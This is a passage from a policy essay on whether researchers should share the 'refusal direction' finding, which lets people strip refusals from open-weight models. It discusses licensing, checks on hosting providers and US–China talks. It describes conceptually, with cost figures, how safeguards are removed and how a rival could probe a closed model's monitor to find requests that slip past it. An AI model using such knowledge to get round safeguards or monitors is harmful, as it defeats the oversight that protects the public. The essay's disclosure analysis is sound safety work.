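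The Commerce Department has a broader power, which it used in 2024 to ban products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Just Security essay suggests using it to bar American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending users' requests to Chinese services. This would apply to large American cloud providers, but it would remove intact Chinese models along with stripped ones and would not affect stripped versions of Meta's and Google's models. The essay warns against a rushed ban, partly because businesses and allied governments would find one arbitrary without published evidence.

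Companies that sell access to models are easier to regulate than people who run them at home. Hadley proposes that these companies run reasonable checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. The Palo Alto service built on GLM-5.3, which launched without robust identity checks, is an obvious candidate for this requirement. Governments could also require companies to keep records and respond to reports of misuse, while still allowing approved security firms to use the models for simulated attacks.

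Developers can impose some conditions through the licences under which they publish weights. Just Security reports that a company with annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3. Moonshot could in principle use that agreement to require safeguards, though Just Security doesn't suggest that it does. Such a requirement wouldn't affect small start-ups, whose revenue would be below the limit, or criminals, who would ignore the licence.

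Duties on commercial services are most useful for the largest models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who wanted a stripped version would need a provider to run it. Hadley points out that this protection disappears if a company in a permissive country offers that service to anyone with an account. There is no such protection for the much smaller models that people most often strip, because people can run those themselves.

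## Should findings like this be shared with rival developers or states?

A country's rules on hosts and sellers apply only within its borders, but research findings cross borders as easily as model weights do. Telling a capable rival about the refusal direction would have carried little risk, because a laboratory that trains its own models could already make one that didn't refuse, and so could a state with authority over such a laboratory. People with few resources gained more from the finding, and they learned of it because the researchers published it openly.

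The table compares four recipients. Its entries are inferences from what each could already do in 2024 and from how people later used the finding.

| Recipient | Gain for protecting models | Gain for removing safeguards | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory with its own weights | Large if a defence exists, since it can change its next model | Very small, since it can train a model that doesn't refuse | Mostly people outside the laboratory |
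| State with its own models | Can require its developers to test and harden new models | Very small, since it can order a model without refusals | People in any country, and its own citizens if the refusals serve censorship |
| State that depends on others' open weights | Learns which safeguards not to rely on, but can't change the original training | Small, since any government can afford retraining | Mostly its own residents |
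| The public | Outside researchers can build and test defences | Largest, especially for people who can run a model but not train one | Victims of fraud and abuse, who had no say |

### What each recipient could do with the finding

A company such as Alibaba or Google has its own base models and decides how much safety fine-tuning to add. If it wants a model that answers everything, it can leave out the examples that teach refusal or retrain a competitor's open-weight model. Abliterating a model with 70 billion weights instead of retraining it would save the company less than $200, but someone without the hardware for retraining may have no other way to remove a model's safeguards.

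These findings are more useful to laboratories for protection, because only they can change a model's training before its release. That is a reason to share the findings with rivals. In Sokhansanj's data, about a third of the stripped models uploaded after March 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, so an American warning that left out Alibaba would not have reached the developer of one of the main sources. Stripped Qwen models can also be used against Americans, for example to write phishing emails.

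A laboratory that learns of a weakness may still do nothing about it, since most of the harm falls on outsiders. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. If so, telling a rival about a weakness does less good than it seems, because the rival often lacks an incentive to act on it.

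The finding is of little use to a government with its own developers, or to the developers themselves, if all they want is a model that complies. It is harder to decide whether to share defences with such a government. Foreign researchers who helped Chinese developers build refusals that survive tampering could make a Chinese model safer to publish, but also make its political censorship harder to undo. When Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its censorship, it relied on the same weakness that lets criminals retrain a model to write malware.

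No known defence reliably withstands that kind of retraining, so the harm to free expression is mostly in the future and would grow as defences improved. Filtering the pretraining data avoids part of the problem, because a developer can leave out weapons biology and keep political history. A government could have the history filtered out too, but it doesn't need help from abroad to do so.

A state that depends on other countries' open weights can't ask Meta or Alibaba to retrain their models, so it benefits mainly by learning the weaknesses of the models it has adopted. For example, if a Nigerian agency built a public service in Yoruba on Llama 3.1 and knew how seldom the model refuses harmful requests in Yoruba, it would add its own filters instead of relying on the model's refusals. The finding also gives such a state a way to remove refusals that suit another country's laws with little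 compute, though the method removes other refusals too.

Publication has the widest range of effects because it reaches everyone from researchers to criminals. Many later defences came from people no laboratory would have briefed in 2024. But publication also reached casual users, some of whom might use the information to commit fraud, and their potential victims could do almost nothing with it.

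### Leaks, stolen weights and weak points

This reasoning assumes that a rival acts as a single reader and keeps the finding to itself, but states seldom do. A ministry might pass a briefing to a dozen institutes and contractors, any of whom could leak it, and the refusal finding is easy to leak because it fits into one sentence. A leak would have given casual users the same finding that publication did, though probably without the working code. Most defenders would not have known about the finding until they heard of the leak. The risk of leaks is therefore a reason to prefer silence to a private briefing, if silence is possible, but it isn't a reason to prefer publication on grounds of safety.

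Talks between rivals can reveal more than either side intends. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue AI safety talks benefit Washington by offering insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese participants can presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way. The refusal finding would have revealed very little of this kind, because Arditi and colleagues worked on models that anyone could download. A company that reported the same weakness in its own closed model would have revealed more.

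A state that stole the weights of a closed model would not face the developer's filters and customer checks. Refusal would be the main safeguard left, and knowing about the refusal direction would help the state remove it. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe accusations of AI theft as one source of mistrust between the United States and China.

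Sharing the finding would help only a little, because a state able to steal the weights could afford to retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as a 70-billion-weight model. If costs rose in proportion to size, the published upper limits would rise to $8,000 for retraining and $200 for abliteration. The real costs could be much higher for so large a model, but they would still be minor for an intelligence service. Almost all the damage would come from the theft, so preventing theft does more good than hiding the refusal direction.

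The worry that publishing a defence reveals its weak points has better support. Muhamed and colleagues' decoys held up against standard ablation but mostly failed once attackers knew how they worked. A skilled rival could make better use of such details than a hobbyist, although the refusal-direction finding itself is usually more useful to hobbyists. With an open-weight model, keeping the defence secret would only delay that rival, who can still retrain the model. Secrecy would help more if the defence ran on the developer's own computers.

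### Five policies under the conditions of 2024

The 2024 study covered models from two Chinese companies, Alibaba and 01.AI, and two American ones, Google and Meta, so telling all the affected developers would have meant telling rivals. The researchers published in full, which informed all four companies at the same time as everyone else. This gave no developer advance notice, but it also meant that the researchers, who were working in a training programme, didn't have to decide which companies and governments to trust.

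The researchers could have warned the developers first. But the developers couldn't repair copies that people had already downloaded, so a warning could only have helped with models they hadn't yet released.

Llama 3 is the best test, since Meta released it nine days before the forum post. If the researchers had finished three months earlier and told Meta at once, Meta could have delayed the release, published the model anyway, or tried to change its training. No one had yet built a defence against ablation, and Meta's own attempt, ReFAT, came later in 2024, so a delay would have had to last many months to make a difference. Meta also released Llama 3 despite published work showing that cheap retraining could remove refusals, and another way of removing them would probably not have changed its decision.

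A warning could still have helped developers and hosting sites. Developers could have tested whether the result held for their unreleased models and prepared an honest account of what their safeguards could and couldn't do. Hosting sites could have decided in advance how to treat altered copies of models. These benefits are modest, but a few weeks' delay would have done the researchers little harm unless another team published first.

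*Sharing defences without the removal details* was not possible in April 2024, because there were no defences to share. It would also have been difficult later, because explaining several of the defences reveals the attack. Anyone who can follow ReFAT's training recipe, for example, also learns what to suppress. A developer could describe Extended Refusal as a set of training examples with longer refusals and leave out why they help, but other researchers would then have trouble testing it properly, since a good test requires attacking the defence.

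Data filtering suits this policy best. A developer can share a filter that removes dangerous biology from training text without mentioning refusal, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list shared filters among their priorities. A filter still reveals which documents its makers considered dangerous. Developers might limit this by sharing the method but keeping the most sensitive terms private.

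In a *closed exchange*, developers and government institutes would have shared the finding only among themselves. To protect the models in the study, the exchange would have needed Chinese members. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics who work with colleagues in a rival country may have to check them against sanctions lists and consult export-control lists, so a private exchange would have involved some paperwork and raised suspicion. It would also have excluded people who later did useful work. INSEP, for example, came from a bank, which a group of model developers would probably not have thought to invite.

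The remaining choice was to withhold the finding, but that wouldn't have stopped other teams from reaching it. Panickssery and Zou's team had both already come close. Suppose five teams were close to the full result and each had a 10% chance per quarter of finding and publishing it. The chance that none of them would do so within a year is 0.9^20, or about 12%. These numbers are invented, and the teams might have lost interest, but a simple idea in a busy field is unlikely to stay secret even if only a few teams are close to it.

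Of the five policies, giving all four developers a short warning before publication seems better than what the researchers did, particularly if they had also left out the permanent edit, but only slightly, because neither change would have protected the models already in circulation. The closed exchange and withholding would both have held back independent work on defences in return for a delay that might have lasted months. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a finding that opened up an entirely new kind of harm, but it seems a poor one for a finding that made an existing practice cheaper.

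### What research on cooperation says

Bucknall and colleagues study when rivals such as the United States and China can safely work together on technical AI safety. They identify four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in a shared system.

Bucknall and colleagues don't apply these tests to the refusal direction, but it would do fairly well on all of them. Ablating it doesn't make a model more capable, and gives a rival little that retraining doesn't. The 2024 experiments exposed no company's secrets, and sending someone a paper gives them no access to the sender's computers. The main danger comes from people outside the exchange, who could use a leaked finding against the public. The four risks mostly concern what a rival might do, though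 they say their list isn't meant to be complete.

The closest parallel in their paper to sharing the finding is the United States giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent someone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Both countries benefited if neither had an unauthorised explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

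The refusal finding is also simple and reveals little about the sender, but the comparison is loose in two ways. The Americans shared a working lock, whereas Arditi and colleagues had shown how to remove a safeguard. The Soviet government also kept its weapons after fitting the locks, but a developer that publishes a model's weights gives copies to other people, including some who want the safeguards removed. The precedent would fit better if two developers of closed models shared a method for keeping their safeguards working.

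Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research: ways to verify claims about AI systems, shared protocols, common infrastructure, and methods for evaluating models. They judge the first two easiest for rivals to share. Interpretability isn't among the four, so their conclusions don't directly settle whether to share findings like this one. In the most relevant part, on evaluation, they warn that techniques for getting the best performance out of a model can also improve a rival's models, as the instruction to "think step by step" did. Ablation makes a model give answers it would otherwise refuse to give, but it doesn't make those answers better, so this is a weaker objection to sharing it.

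Their preference for protocols suggests that rivals could share a testing rule more easily than the finding itself. They could agree to require the test that Hadley wants, in which developers test an open-weight model with its refusals removed before publishing it, without agreeing on how to remove them. Each developer would use whatever method worked best on its own model and could keep the details private. Sharing the results would need more care than sharing the rule, because a rival or criminal who read that a stripped model was good at designing pathogens would know which model to download.

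Scientists from different countries have already reached similar conclusions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its 2026 successor had participants from 13 countries, including people from Alibaba, Google DeepMind and Meta, three of the four companies whose models were in the 2024 study.

In the 2026 document, Bengio and colleagues describe much safety research as an "area of mutual interest", in which competitors can share results without giving up much. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. They say countries share an interest in preventing the misuse of open-weight models, because the risks spread across borders and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Their priorities include testing how a model behaves after someone has deliberately retrained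 it for harm, and filtering training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

The aviation comparison is encouraging, but it assumes that both companies lose when a plane crashes. Bengio and colleagues make the same assumption about AI when they write that no country benefits when malicious actors gain new abilities. This is plausible for pandemics but less so for hacking, since some governments want tools for attacking other countries' networks and may tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. The document also sets research priorities but doesn't commit anyone to disclosing anything.

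The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) is similar evidence of goodwill. It lists as authors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who work in China and also sit on the Singapore steering committee. That report and the Singapore documents mostly compile published research. They show that experts from rival countries can agree on how to describe the risks, which is easier than agreeing to share an unpublished weakness.

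Scientists in the United States and China also cooperate without any government plan. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. A policy of keeping ordinary interpretability results from Chinese researchers would therefore have disrupted existing partnerships, and it would also have been hard to enforce.

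### What the US–China dialogue covers

The American and Chinese governments might one day exchange findings about safeguards through an existing channel, but so far they have mostly described sharing information about incidents and general practice. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Open-weight releases conflict with this aim because they make the model available to everyone, including non-state actors.

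In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An exchange of views could include technical findings, but it doesn't have to.

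The incident channel is just as loosely defined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, points out that the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents but not to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

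A stripped model posted on a website probably wouldn't reach such a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would likely focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a stripped Chinese model contributed to an attack like that in America, the two sides might use the channel to communicate about it. But they would be doing so after the damage, whereas a technical exchange would aim to deal with the weakness beforehand.

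Bessent has mentioned subjects closer to the refusal finding. Future discussions could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Such a limited technical exchange could include a rule that developers test open-weight models with their refusals removed, though Bessent didn't mention one.

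Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed what these would be. Neither report describes an exchange of findings about how safeguards work or fail.

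Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump also told other leaders at the summit that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An exchange of testing methods wouldn't require common regulation, so that objection may apply less to it than to a treaty.

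### When the same reasoning would fail

The case for telling rivals about the refusal direction depends on facts that may not hold for the next finding. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards already cost less than $200. If it had cost $2 million, a $5 alternative would have given small states and criminal groups an ability they didn't have, and the researchers would have had a much stronger reason to withhold the method.

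A finding about the monitors that protect closed models could be riskier to share with a rival. Suppose a researcher discovers that a company's monitor misses harmful requests written in a certain style. A rival state can train a model that doesn't refuse, but that model may be less capable, as K3 was in the British and American tests. A way past the safeguards on stronger models could therefore be more useful to that state than any method of removing the safeguards from its own.

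The company could also repair its monitor, since it runs on the company's own machines. As in ordinary computer security, a private warning would then let the company protect every user before attackers heard of the flaw. Publishing first would let anyone with an account exploit it, including people who could never have obtained the weights. For a finding of this kind, warning the developer first is clearly better, although the researcher might reasonably set a deadline so that the company couldn't bury the problem.

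Stolen weights would also matter more here, because a rival that had the weights and a description of the monitor could see the activations the monitor reads. It could practise on its own computers until it found requests that passed the monitor, then send them to the real service. Companies could still tell one another that monitors of a certain type have a certain weakness, while keeping their own settings private. Bucknall and colleagues describe a comparable limit in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

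The equipment needed to exploit a finding also matters. If that required a data centre, hobbyists could not use the finding, and the main concern would be sharing it with a rival state.
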